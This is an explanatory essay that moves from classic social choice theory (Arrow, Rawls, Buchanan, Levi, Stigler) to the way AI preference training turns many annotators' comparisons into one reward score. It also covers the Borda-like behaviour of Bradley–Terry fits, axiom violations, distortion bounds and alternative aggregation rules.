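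Ana, for example, might want the clinic for herself but think that fairness favours the park. If Ben and Cy share her view of fairness, the town can adopt it, and Arrow's theorem poses no obstacle. If they disagree about fairness, the original problem returns. Arrow intended the rankings in his theorem to include people's ideas about justice as well as their tastes, so asking citizens to vote according to their moral views avoids the problem only if they agree.

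People may instead agree on how to decide. Arrow observed that some people value democracy enough to accept whatever it produces. In 1963 he added that people may adopt a rule for convenience without its outcomes "being treated as evaluations by anyone in particular" (quoted in Isaac Levi, *Conflict and Social Agency*, 1982). On this view the voters decide, success means following the accepted rule, and the losers comply because they accept the rule even when they dislike the result.

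The town's majority cycle shows that this kind of agreement can be fragile. Each of the three voting orders gives the town a different project. Anyone who works this out will rank the voting orders as they rank the projects, so a vote on the voting order produces the same cycle. It is easier to agree on a procedure before anyone can tell who it will favour.

### Rawls and agreement for different reasons

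John Rawls built this ignorance into *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or religion. In 1951, according to Stigler's 1980 lectures, Rawls had instead proposed asking a group of competent judges to settle many particular conflicts, then looking for a principle that predicted their decisions. Stigler thought one might call this elitist, and doubted that any such principle would be found. He suspected that Rawls had later found the results hard to systematise and possibly hard to accept.

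In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how people who disagree deeply about religion and the purpose of life could share a constitution. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which they support the same principles for different reasons. A Christian may defend religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives.

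Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. A brewer and a temperance preacher both want courts to enforce contracts, but if each tolerates the other only because neither can win, their peace will last only until one of them grows stronger. In an overlapping consensus, both would keep their shared principles even if their own side gained power, and Rawls considered this stability the mark of success.

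Rawls required his principles to be acceptable only to "reasonable" citizens, who are willing to offer fair terms to people with other beliefs and to keep to them. A zealot who wants to outlaw every faith but his own keeps his basic rights and must obey the law, but his objection does not count against the principles. Stigler's consensus also depended on setting aside the objections of thieves, but he gave no reason for doing so. Rawls at least gave a criterion, although people who fail it may think it was written to exclude them.

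Rawls's agreement also covers only the basic structure of politics, such as equal liberties, the right to vote and a minimum income. He excluded even his own principle about helping the worst off from these constitutional essentials, because people could reasonably disagree about it. Ana, Ben and Cy could therefore agree on all the essentials and still have to vote on the clinic, the park and the road.

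### Buchanan and the test of consent

Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected to seeking a social ordering at all. He argued that if only individuals have ends, society has no preferences that could be consistent or inconsistent. If society is instead a being with its own ends, we should judge its choices by those ends, which we have no reason to derive from its citizens' values. Buchanan thought that Arrow had combined the two views and that the combination was incoherent.

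He also saw an advantage in majority cycles. If every project can lose to some other project, no majority can impose its choice permanently, and this year's losers may win next year. The argument works well for annual budgets but less well for roads, which a town seldom removes once they are built.

The economist's job changes if there is no social objective to maximise. *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (Buchanan 1959) proposes that economists treat a reform as a hypothesis that everyone could gain from it. They would design a package that includes compensation for anyone who would otherwise lose, and the people affected would test the hypothesis by accepting or rejecting the package. *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al* (Boettke 2013) summarises the idea as meaning that a reform has failed if it does not produce a consensus.

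The repeal of the Corn Laws shows how Buchanan's approach differs from Kaldor's test. Using the earlier invented figures, Kaldor's economist compares the bread buyers' gain of £10 million with the landowners' loss of £6 million and calls repeal an improvement. Buchanan's economist offers the landowners perhaps £7 million and sees whether they accept. The landowners judge their own loss, so nobody has to compare satisfactions. Buchanan wrote in the 1959 article that "only through the compensation device" can one discover what counts as an improvement (quoted in Students For Liberty, 2024).

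But a refusal is hard to interpret. The landowners may value the law at more than £7 million, or they may be holding out for a higher payment, since the buyers would still gain if they paid £9.9 million. If every landowner has a veto, each can hold out this way. Buchanan was therefore willing to accept near-unanimous agreement.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock worked out how much agreement a group should require for a decision. The fewer votes a rule requires, the more likely it is that others will impose decisions on you, but requiring more votes makes bargaining slower and more expensive. A sensible person prefers the rule that minimizes the sum of these two costs. The invented figures below are for one resident of a town with 100 voters.

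| Votes needed | Expected loss from decisions that others impose | Expected cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | £40 | £10 | £50 |
| 67 | £20 | £18 | £38 |
| 90 | £6 | £45 | £51 |
| 100 | £0 | £120 | £120 |

This resident would choose a two-thirds rule for ordinary decisions. Residents might agree unanimously on such a rule if they choose it before they know which side they will be on in later votes. Anyone who lost a later vote would then have accepted the rule that decided it. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people's interests differ for reasons other than ignorance, so they did not share Friedman's hope that information would remove most disagreement.

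Almost nobody has consented to a constitution in this way, because most people are born under one. Requiring everyone's agreement to change it gives great power to whoever benefits from it now. Buchanan accepted in *The Limits of Liberty* that if no change could win everyone's agreement, we must judge the existing legal order Pareto optimal, even if some people are discontented. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it gave slave owners £20 million and the enslaved nothing. Under the consent test, the payment can count as the price of the owners' agreement, but no one had asked the enslaved to agree to the legal order from which the bargaining started.

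Buchanan replied that reform has to begin from where people are, whether or not they got there justly. He also distrusted thinkers who describe a good society in detail, because he suspected they would be willing to impose it. He preferred to call good whatever emerges from agreement among free people. But in the same chapter he looked for constitutional changes on which everyone "might conceptually agree". Since this agreement is hypothetical, someone has to judge what people would accept, and that gives experts back much of the authority they lose when actual consent is required.

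The passage from Knight at the head of that chapter is also hard to reconcile with Buchanan's 1954 view that only individuals have ends. Knight says there that social change depends on thinking of society as "a real unit", and quite literally as a moral community.

### Levi on choosing without an answer

Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, thought Buchanan was wrong to find a contradiction in Arrow. A person can make other people's welfare her goal, and a government can do the same for its citizens. Economists already write as if families and firms had preferences, without believing in group minds. Levi counted a group as an agent if it makes sense to criticise its choices by the standards of rational choice.

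Levi himself rejected the demand for a complete ranking, for individuals as well as groups. He thought people could act rationally with a conflict of values unresolved, whereas most theories of rational choice require them to resolve it first. He used Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Whatever the man does, he need not believe that it was best all things considered.

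Levi also used a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds one red, 89 white and ten blue balls. He chooses first between options A and B, and then between options C and D.

| Option | Red (1 ball) | White (89 balls) | Blue (10 balls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
| C | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |
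| D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Within each pair, a white ball pays the same whichever option he chooses, so only the red and blue balls matter. On the standard theory, both choices depend on whether the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times the step from $1 million to $5 million. If it is, he should choose A and C; if it is worth less, B and D. But Allais found that prudent people most often choose A and D.

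Levi argues that they may not know whether the first step is worth ten times the second. The standard theory then doesn't determine which option to choose, so they compare the worst outcomes. A guarantees $1 million and B might pay nothing, so they take A. C and D could both pay nothing, but the next worst result is $1 million with C and $5 million with D, so they take D. They have chosen sensibly without deciding which option they prefer overall.

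Levi thought Arrow's theorem supports the same approach for groups. Under Arrow's conditions, society cannot copy one citizen's ranking or compare people's gains, so it has no grounds for resolving its conflicts. The contradiction arises because Arrow still requires society to resolve them. If we drop that requirement, the town council can admit that it does not know how to weigh Ana's claim against Ben's and Cy's. It might build the park because that decision would be the easiest for a later council to reverse. Ana loses, but nobody has declared the park better than the clinic, and she can raise her claim again next year.

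This accurately describes how many committees work, but someone still has the power to settle ends, because someone has to choose the secondary test. A preference for reversible projects, for example, will usually favour parks over hospitals. A council that never settles its priorities may also cycle through the same options, as Arrow had warned. Levi himself found it troubling to forbid a group to resolve any of its conflicts. He thought that comparisons between people are sometimes justified, and that even a dictatorial rule might be justified for some kinds of decision.

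### What Stigler came to believe

Stigler grew less confident in a consensus over the years. In *A Dialogue on the Proper Economic Role of the State* (Stigler and Samuelson, 1963), he said that an adequate answer to what governments should do about the economy would need a fairly detailed statement of American society's major values, including the relative importance of defence, personal freedom and equality. He expected that such a statement would probably satisfy no one, and he did not attempt one. Twenty years earlier he had recommended this inquiry to economists as a second discipline.

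By then he was more interested in how governments behave. He suggested that politicians like policies that visibly help a few people at a small cost to many. They would rather give $50 to each of a million people than $1 to each of 150 million. The second policy is worth three times as much in total, but people notice a cheque for $50.

Stigler developed this idea in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which argued that an industry generally obtains regulation for its own benefit. The usual explanation had been that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Suppose a sugar tariff costs ten million households £2 a year each and gives 50 growers £300,000 each. The households lose £20 million and the growers gain £15 million, so the tariff fails a compensation test. But each grower has good reason to pay for lobbyists, and few households will change their vote over £2.

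The 1980 lectures extended this argument to economists, who had long seen themselves as efficiency experts for a society with acceptable goals and poor methods. Stigler now called this view "profoundly mistaken", although it resembles his own 1948 claim that economists hardly ever disagree about goals. He pointed out that people had argued about goals throughout the period. The economist Thomas Malthus, for example, defended the protection of British farming because he wanted a country with both agriculture and commerce. Stigler also found it odd that economists assume people pursue their interests intelligently in shops but blunder for centuries in politics. He said that many policies are mistaken, but "they are not mistaken for their supporters".

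Friedman attributed the dispute over the minimum wage to different predictions about its effects. Stigler had moved far from this view. He thought that American trade unions backed the law because it protected their members, who earned more than the minimum, from competition by lower-paid workers. If the unions already understood the law's effects, better forecasts would not change their minds.

Stigler was equally critical of where economists get their own values. He said they find their ethics "wherever they can" and drop an ethical theory when it offends the public. Alfred Marshall noticed that utilitarian reasoning seemed to favour taxes on necessities over taxes on luxuries, because people cut back less on necessities when the price rises and so lose less satisfaction. He rejected the conclusion because it ignored people's ability to pay. In 1912 Arthur Pigou called the poor "abnormally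 incompetent" at investing in themselves and their children, but by 1924 he thought it a libel to accuse the whole class of incapacity. Stigler wondered whether Pigou's view had simply changed with society's. He concluded that economists are "well received in the measure that we preach what the society wishes to hear".

In these lectures, Stigler kept part of his 1943 position. He still believed that ends come from society and that economists cannot calculate them. He said that cases like Marshall's are a reason to accept the community's values "with whatever inconsistencies they contain". But inconsistent values are not the "organized" ends of 1943, and he no longer relied on a consensus to hold society together. He now described policies that a substantial minority accept mainly because doing so "spares them a term in jail".

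Stigler had therefore abandoned the central claim but kept the kind of reasoning that had weakened it. He inferred in 1943 that people agreed on ends, since their society had not broken down, and in 1980 that policies served somebody's purpose, since they had lasted. Both times he neglected other reasons why societies and policies last, including habit, ignorance and the difficulty of organising a change. He was right that anyone who blames mistakes for long-lived policies needs a theory of mistakes. But his own account of the sugar tariff comes close to supplying one, because a household with £2 at stake has little reason to learn what the tariff does.

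In 1971 Stigler supported his theory of regulation with the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new airline start flying the main national routes since its creation in 1938. This suited the existing airlines. But in 1978 Congress voted to phase out the board's control of routes and fares, as many economists had urged, although most of the large airlines had opposed it. If the industry had obtained the regulation and still benefited from it, a defender of the theory has to explain why the industry could not keep it. One possible explanation is that legislators and passengers had learned how much cheaper flights were on routes within California and Texas, which the board did not control.

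## How AI training turns many people's judgments into one score

Congress changed its aims for the airlines after years of public argument. Companies that train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, must also choose aims for their systems, but they leave part of that decision to a formula. Nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. So companies collect these choices from many people and use them to compute a single score for each possible answer. That score is a social objective, and the formula settles disagreements that the people may never have discussed.

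### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI, describes this method, which has three stages.

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a user's question. People known as annotators look at two answers at a time and choose the better one.
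2. The company trains a second system, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits the annotators' choices.
3. The company adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

The reward model usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

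P(A beats B) = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>)).

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores, each answer has a 50 per cent chance. If A's score is 0.41 higher, its chance is 60 per cent, and if it is 1.1 higher, 75 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for a wrong prediction increases with the prediction's confidence, so a gap grows only as far as the annotators' choices support it.

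Annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model might write. The reward model therefore computes each score from the text of the prompt and answer, which lets it score answers that nobody has judged.

### One taste and many mistakes

The formula gives A the same score whoever is judging. If annotators choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, the best fit puts A's score 0.41 above B's. The usual interpretation is that everyone shares a taste that mildly favours A, but picks B 40 per cent of the time by mistake or on a whim. The figures would be the same if 60 per cent of the annotators always preferred A and 40 per cent always preferred B, so the formula treats a lasting disagreement between two groups as random variation around one person's taste.

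In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical" user, whose utility best explains everyone's choices. Like the economists' representative agent, this user may resemble nobody in the population. A company that uses the formula assumes a consensus before anyone has compared two answers, whereas Stigler at least inferred his from a society's survival.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

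The fitted scores rank the answers by the Borda count, a points-based voting rule, if annotators make enough comparisons and compare all pairs equally often, and if each answer can receive any score.

Raising answer A's score while the others stay fixed raises its predicted chance of winning each of its comparisons. If A wins more often than the scores predict, raising its score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering its score does. At the best fit neither change helps, so A's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The same is true of every other answer.

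An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals. (Counting each answer's comparison with itself as a draw gives all the answers the same rivals.) The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual average win rates. Those win rates are rescaled Borda counts, because the Borda count in effect gives an answer one point each time someone ranks it above another answer.

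According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the central equation in 1929, in a paper on ranking tournament players. Researchers rediscovered it several times before applying it to language models.

### A third answer changes the winner

Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
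|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, so it gets the highest score, although three of the five annotators prefer A to B. If we set A's score at zero, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. With these scores, the formula predicts that A beats B 42 per cent of the time, A beats C 78 per cent and B beats C 82 per cent. These predictions match each answer's average exactly, but they put A below 50 per cent against B, when the actual figure is 60 per cent.

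Without C, only the comparison between A and B is left. A wins it by 60 per cent to 40, so A gets the higher score, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. The fitted scores therefore violate Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count did in the town. Arrow's theorem implies that some failure of this kind was unavoidable, because the scores meet his other conditions when every answer can have any score.

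A supporter of the method could say that B deserves to win. Nobody ranks it last, whereas two annotators rank A last, below even C, which suggests that they strongly dislike A. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and that its critics object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Either kind of answer could be a reasonable choice in a particular case. But the evidence that the two annotators strongly dislike A exists only because the language model happened to write C.

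The scores also depend on how many versions of each answer the model writes. Suppose the annotators compare four versions of answer A, four of B and one of C, and choose at random between versions of the same answer. Then the versions of A score highest. If the model writes C in three slightly different wordings, the versions of B score highest. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone then has to decide which answers count as alike.

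The third stage of training can magnify a narrow lead. In the ideal case, training multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(*s* × score), where *s* measures how strongly the company trains the model to favour high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the model was equally likely to write A, B and C before this stage, then with *s* at one it writes B about 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. With *s* at ten, it writes B about 95 per cent of the time and rarely writes the answer that most annotators prefer to B.

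Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the scores. In this example, A would then come first because it wins both of its contests. But a 3–2 vote would count as much as a 5–0 vote, so the reward model would get no information about the size of the minority.

### When scores depend on features

A working reward model has to compute every answer's score in the same way, so it can't give each answer whatever score fits best. In the simplest case the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the answer's features. These features are usually numbers that a language model computes from the text, and training sets the weights.

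A linear score may be unable to express the ranking people want. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, which we can think of as length. A linear score must either rise or fall with length, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings and can never put the medium-length answer first, even if every annotator does.

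Linear scores can fail even when this problem does not arise. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, assume that some set of weights fits each annotator's ranking perfectly, and that the reward model has everyone's complete ranking. They then ask whether the fitted scores meet two conditions:

- Pareto optimality: the scores respect every unanimous preference, as Arrow's Pareto condition requires.
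- Pairwise majority consistency: if some linear score agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted score produces that same ranking.

The Bradley–Terry fit can violate both. So can any method that minimises a total penalty for disagreeing with annotators, if the penalty on each comparison is a standard convex one, meaning roughly that each further step in the wrong direction adds at least as much penalty as the last. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say correcting it leaves the result intact.

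Fitting a reward model can reverse a preference that nobody disputes. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how, using a case with one annotator. In the version below, which uses invented features, the annotator's score for an answer is its warmth plus half its detail. The squares of the reward model's weights must add up to one.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
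|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers Z to Y, but the fitted scores put Y above Z. X differs from both Y and Z by at least one unit of detail, so putting nearly all the weight on detail improves the fit a lot. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order worsens the fit only slightly. The best fit therefore gives detail a weight of about 1 and warmth a weight of about 0.06.

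Ge and colleagues' result needs no explicit budget for the weights, because disagreement between annotators also keeps them small. Large weights lead to confident predictions, and whenever annotators disagree about a pair, some of them will contradict a confident prediction. Training then puts weight on the features that matter in the most frequent or most clear-cut comparisons.

Fitting the scores to majority decisions instead of individual choices restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the majority's preferred answer in each pair can reverse a unanimous preference. Sometimes no linear score agrees with every majority, so the method must go against one of them, and its data don't distinguish a 3–2 majority from a 5–0 one.

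However, a rule can meet both conditions. Ge and colleagues construct one that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that a linear score could put there without reversing any unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. The rule also ranks an answer first if more than half of the annotators do, and a winning answer stays first if an annotator moves it up their ranking. But the rule assumes that linear scores can express every annotator's ranking.

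Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Both conditions can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail if the score comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the network's weights are suitably limited. In both cases, two features and three annotators are enough for a failure. Hollender and Kraiczy expect that the same can happen with deeper networks, including the transformers used in language models, but have not proved it.

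With better data, a linear fit can respect every unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it does so when the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly, the differences between paired answers are all equally large, and at least two annotators have different tastes. Covering the directions evenly is not sufficient if the sizes of the differences vary. Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, though they doubt that it is always desirable. If 51 per cent of annotators have one taste and 49 per cent another, majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt the larger group's taste completely, and to switch completely if two in a hundred annotators change sides.

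Nasipuri and colleagues instead calculate how far scores must depart from linearity to satisfy both conditions. They allow a separate correction to each answer's score, which works for any set of rankings. Where majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of those preferences but keep every unanimous one. However, a correction for one answer does not help score an answer that nobody has compared, so they also look for weights that, without corrections, violate few unanimous or majority preferences. On one dataset that records each annotator's choices, those weights produced 16.12 per cent fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

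The proofs show that reversals can happen but not how often, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. A large group of annotators will also seldom agree unanimously. But some companies judge answers by a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Hollender and Kraiczy point out that each principle then counts as a voter. One answer will often be better on all three principles, and a reward model could still give it the lower score.

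### How much average welfare can be lost

Even a reward model that respects everyone's rankings may favor answers that do people little good on average, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the person cares. Gölz and colleagues calculate how large the loss could be. They assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry formula based on those utilities. A user whose utilities for two answers differ by *d* picks the one they prefer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*βd*)), where *β* is the same for everyone. A high *β* means people almost always choose the answer they prefer.

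Suppose *β* is 5. One user in five has a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, and the rest have 0 for A and 0.1 for B. The minority almost always choose A, while the majority choose B only 62 per cent of the time because the difference matters little to them. A and B therefore each win about half their comparisons, although A's average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. If there are many answers like B and only one like A, they all win about half their comparisons, and a company with one comparison from each user can only guess which is A. It will almost certainly pick an answer with 40 per cent of A's average utility.

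Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the best possible average utility and the average utility a method achieves its distortion. They prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + exp(−*β*)) / (1 − exp(−*β*)),

however many users there are. They also prove that the Borda count's distortion never exceeds the square of this figure.

| *β* | Chance of choosing the better answer when utilities differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
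|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as people choose more reliably. When people are hesitant, the share who choose A rises almost in proportion to how much they prefer it, so the total reflects the strength of their preferences. But if they choose the better answer almost every time, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. Gölz and colleagues show that for large *β*, the Borda count's worst-case loss is at least about *β*, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

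These figures apply when training can change the language model without limit. The penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour can make the loss far worse. Suppose *β* is 10 and nearly all comparisons set A or B against a third answer, C, which the model almost never writes and can't learn to write often. One user in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Everyone else has 1 for C, 0.1 for A and 0 for B. C nearly always wins, but the minority's support means B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. Training then moves the model from A to B, although A's average utility is about 500 times B's.

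In general, the loss in such cases grows exponentially with *β*. But this example requires comparisons with C to outnumber those between A and B by tens of thousands to one. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether such a severe loss can occur when the compared answers are a fair sample of what the model writes. Nash learning, an alternative that doesn't use a single score, never exceeds the distortion in the table's third column, even with the penalty.

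All these bounds describe worst cases, assume that training finds the best fit, and treat each prompt separately. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models, ranks the models with the same formula. Gölz and colleagues therefore warn that its top model might serve users much worse on average than a lower-ranked one.

Averaging utilities requires a common unit for different people's gains. Gölz and colleagues supply one by using the same *β* for everyone, which measures each person's gains by how consistently they choose. This resembles Ng's proposal to count noticeable steps in happiness and has a similar weakness. A careful annotator who cares little about an answer may choose it every time, while a distracted one who cares a great deal sometimes clicks the wrong button. With a common *β*, the careful annotator appears to care more.

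### Errors and differences in values

Defenders of the standard method can reply that annotators are often judging accuracy. Whether a program runs and when a treaty took effect have right answers, so it is correct to treat disagreement about them as noise. Representing the minority view would make the system less accurate. Condorcet showed in 1785 why pooling judgments works in such cases. If each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

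Ge and colleagues accept this argument where people are estimating a common truth, but not where they have different values or priorities. Many prompts involve both. When a patient asks whether to continue a harsh treatment, annotators may disagree about how well it works and about how much discomfort a few extra months are worth. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both disagreements the same way, so a company needs other evidence to separate them.

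An AI developer could ask the same annotators to compare the same answers again, once they have had time to forget their first choice. Suppose 60 per cent choose A over B. If they all have the same taste and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A each time, only 52 per cent will make the same choice twice. If 60 per cent firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, nearly everyone will repeat their choice.

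Repetition detects only carelessness, however, because an annotator who is wrong about the year the treaty took effect will make the same mistake again. The company could show annotators the treaty, or the results of trials of the treatment, and see whether their choices converge. Disagreement that disappears was probably about the facts, while disagreement that persists among people who accept the same facts and understand the question the same way is probably about values.

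Patterns across prompts also help distinguish random errors from real preferences. Random errors on different prompts should be unrelated, but someone who values bluntness will tend to choose the blunt answer whatever the subject. To find such patterns, a company needs more than one comparison from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per annotator, a company cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. In some models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which types of people the population contains and in what proportions. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

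A company can make these checks only if it records who made each choice. If it keeps only the vote totals for each answer, it can still fit a reward model, but it can't tell whether a 60–40 split came from careless annotators or from two groups who want different things.

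## Public input and alternatives to a single AI objective

A company that finds lasting disagreements among its annotators has to decide whose wishes its language model will follow. Fitting one score to everybody's choices is already such a decision, because it roughly applies a voting rule called the Borda count. Researchers have developed other rules, and companies have asked the public how their models should behave. Some philosophers think developers should not add up preferences at all.

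### Other ways to combine preferences

A developer can put the worst-off group first. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed fitting a separate reward model to each group of annotators with similar tastes, then training the language model to raise the average score of the lowest-scoring group. Suppose a medical chatbot has 100 users, and a detailed answer is worth 9 to each of the 80 who like detail and 2 to each of the 20 who find it frightening, while a gentle summary is worth 5 to everyone. The detailed answer has the higher overall average, 7.6 against 5, but the summary is better under this rule because the lowest group average is 5 instead of 2.

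The result depends on how the company groups its users. If it grouped the same users by country, and every country had the same mixture of tastes, each group would average 7.6 with the detailed answer, and the rule would lead the company to give that answer. The company must also know which group is worst off. Reward models can't show this, because annotators' choices reveal only the gaps between a group's scores, not their levels.

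Another rule looks for a lottery over answers that no majority would want to replace. If the model writes answer *y* with probability *p*<sub>y</sub>, then for every answer *x*,

Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*<sub>y</sub> P(*x* beats *y*) ≤ 1/2,

where an answer counts as beating itself half the time. In other words, no single answer would beat a random draw from the lottery more than half the time. In the town whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the lottery gives the clinic, the park and the road a one-third chance each. Nash learning searches for such a lottery by making a model compete with a copy of itself to write the answer people prefer. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it works directly from people's comparisons.

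In the earlier example with five annotators, the lottery always picks A, because A beats each rival by 60 per cent to 40. This holds however many versions of C the model writes, whereas the presence of C raised B's fitted score above A's. However, two of the five annotators always get the answer they like least. The rule also takes no account of how strongly people feel, and when majorities do form a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers.

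Proportional rules give each group a share of the outcome that matches its size. In 2025 Halpern and three colleagues proposed replacing the single reward model with a collection of them. If 40 per cent of annotators prefer one answer to another, about 40 per cent of the reward models should score it higher. A chatbot could then show several answers, each scored highest by a different reward model. If it shows five answers to a question on which 100 people have views, a strict proportional rule lets any 20 who agree choose one of the five.

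That rule gives no place to a group of ten, but it gives one to 20 people who want a cruel answer. Proportionality also works only when the thing being allocated can be divided. A hospital with one kidney cannot split it 60/40 between the majority's patient and the minority's. It could let the minority's view decide who gets 40 out of every 100 kidneys, but each patient would still either get a kidney or go without.

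### What each rule does to people

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare rules for combining people's preferences by calculating how each rule would affect those people. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features.

Suppose an AI system chooses which of two patients receives a kidney. The younger patient would gain four more years of life than the older one but has waited two years less. If the system always chooses the younger patient, the recipient gains two more years of life on average than if it had tossed a coin, and has waited one year less. These two numbers, +2 and −1, are the system's impact. Ana gives a year of life and a year of waiting equal weight, so for her the change is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Ben gives a year of waiting three times as much weight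 as a year of life, so for him it is worth 2 − 3 = −1.

The same sum gives any system's effect on any person. Welfare is a linear function of impact but depends on the model's internal settings in a complicated way, so the planner's problem is much easier to solve in terms of impact. The planner can find the best possible impact by linear programming, a standard method, and then work back to a model that produces it. A promise such as "nobody may lose more than half a unit" adds another linear condition.

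Wojtowicz and colleagues used this method to compare four rules. A utilitarian system maximises average welfare. A system with standard training fits one set of weights to everyone's pooled choices. A random dictatorship decides each question as one randomly chosen person would. A harm-bounded system maximises average welfare but keeps every person's welfare above some floor.

A random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's report counts only when that person is drawn. Standard training has almost the same effect. If a system chooses each option as often as its fitted scores predict people would, the effect is the same as asking a randomly chosen annotator each time. This assumes that the training questions resemble later ones. The equivalence also fails if the company trains the system to always pick the higher-scoring option.

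A random dictatorship can do badly when a few people care a great deal. Suppose an option is worth 1 to each of nine people and −10 to a tenth. Rejecting it is better overall, but a random dictatorship accepts it 90 per cent of the time, which does more harm on average than a coin toss would. To see how often this happens, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to calculate how much of the best possible average welfare a random dictatorship loses.

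| Data | Who chose, and what they chose between | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Survey respondents, about 400 times each, between two patients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 people in five countries, between language models' answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 19 people with a stake in a food charity, 45 times each, between recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
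| Moral Machine | Visitors to a website, 100 to 500 times each, between groups of characters in a trolley problem | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A margin of 0.66 means the larger side has 83 per cent support on an average question. The loss is smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features should count in an option's favour and differed over how much, so siding with a random person seldom hurt others badly. In the other two sets, people disagreed about whether features should count for or against an option.

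In the Community Alignment data, the utilitarian rule, standard training and the random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Only the harm-bounded system prevented this, but its average welfare fell as the floor rose. Nearly all of that decline came from a few people whose floors limited what the system could do.

In the kidney example, if nine people share Ana's weights and one has Ben's, always choosing the younger patient is worth 0.8 on average. With a floor of zero, the system has to toss a coin to protect Ben, and the average gain disappears. The system does better if it can make up Ben's loss in another kind of decision. Suppose siding with Ben there is worth 1 to him and −0.2 to each of the others, and siding with the others reverses the signs. A utilitarian system would side with the nine both times, leaving them with 1.2 each and Ben with −2,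 an average of 0.88. With a floor of zero, the system sides with the nine over kidneys and with Ben on the other decision. They get 0.8 each and he gets 0, an average of 0.72.

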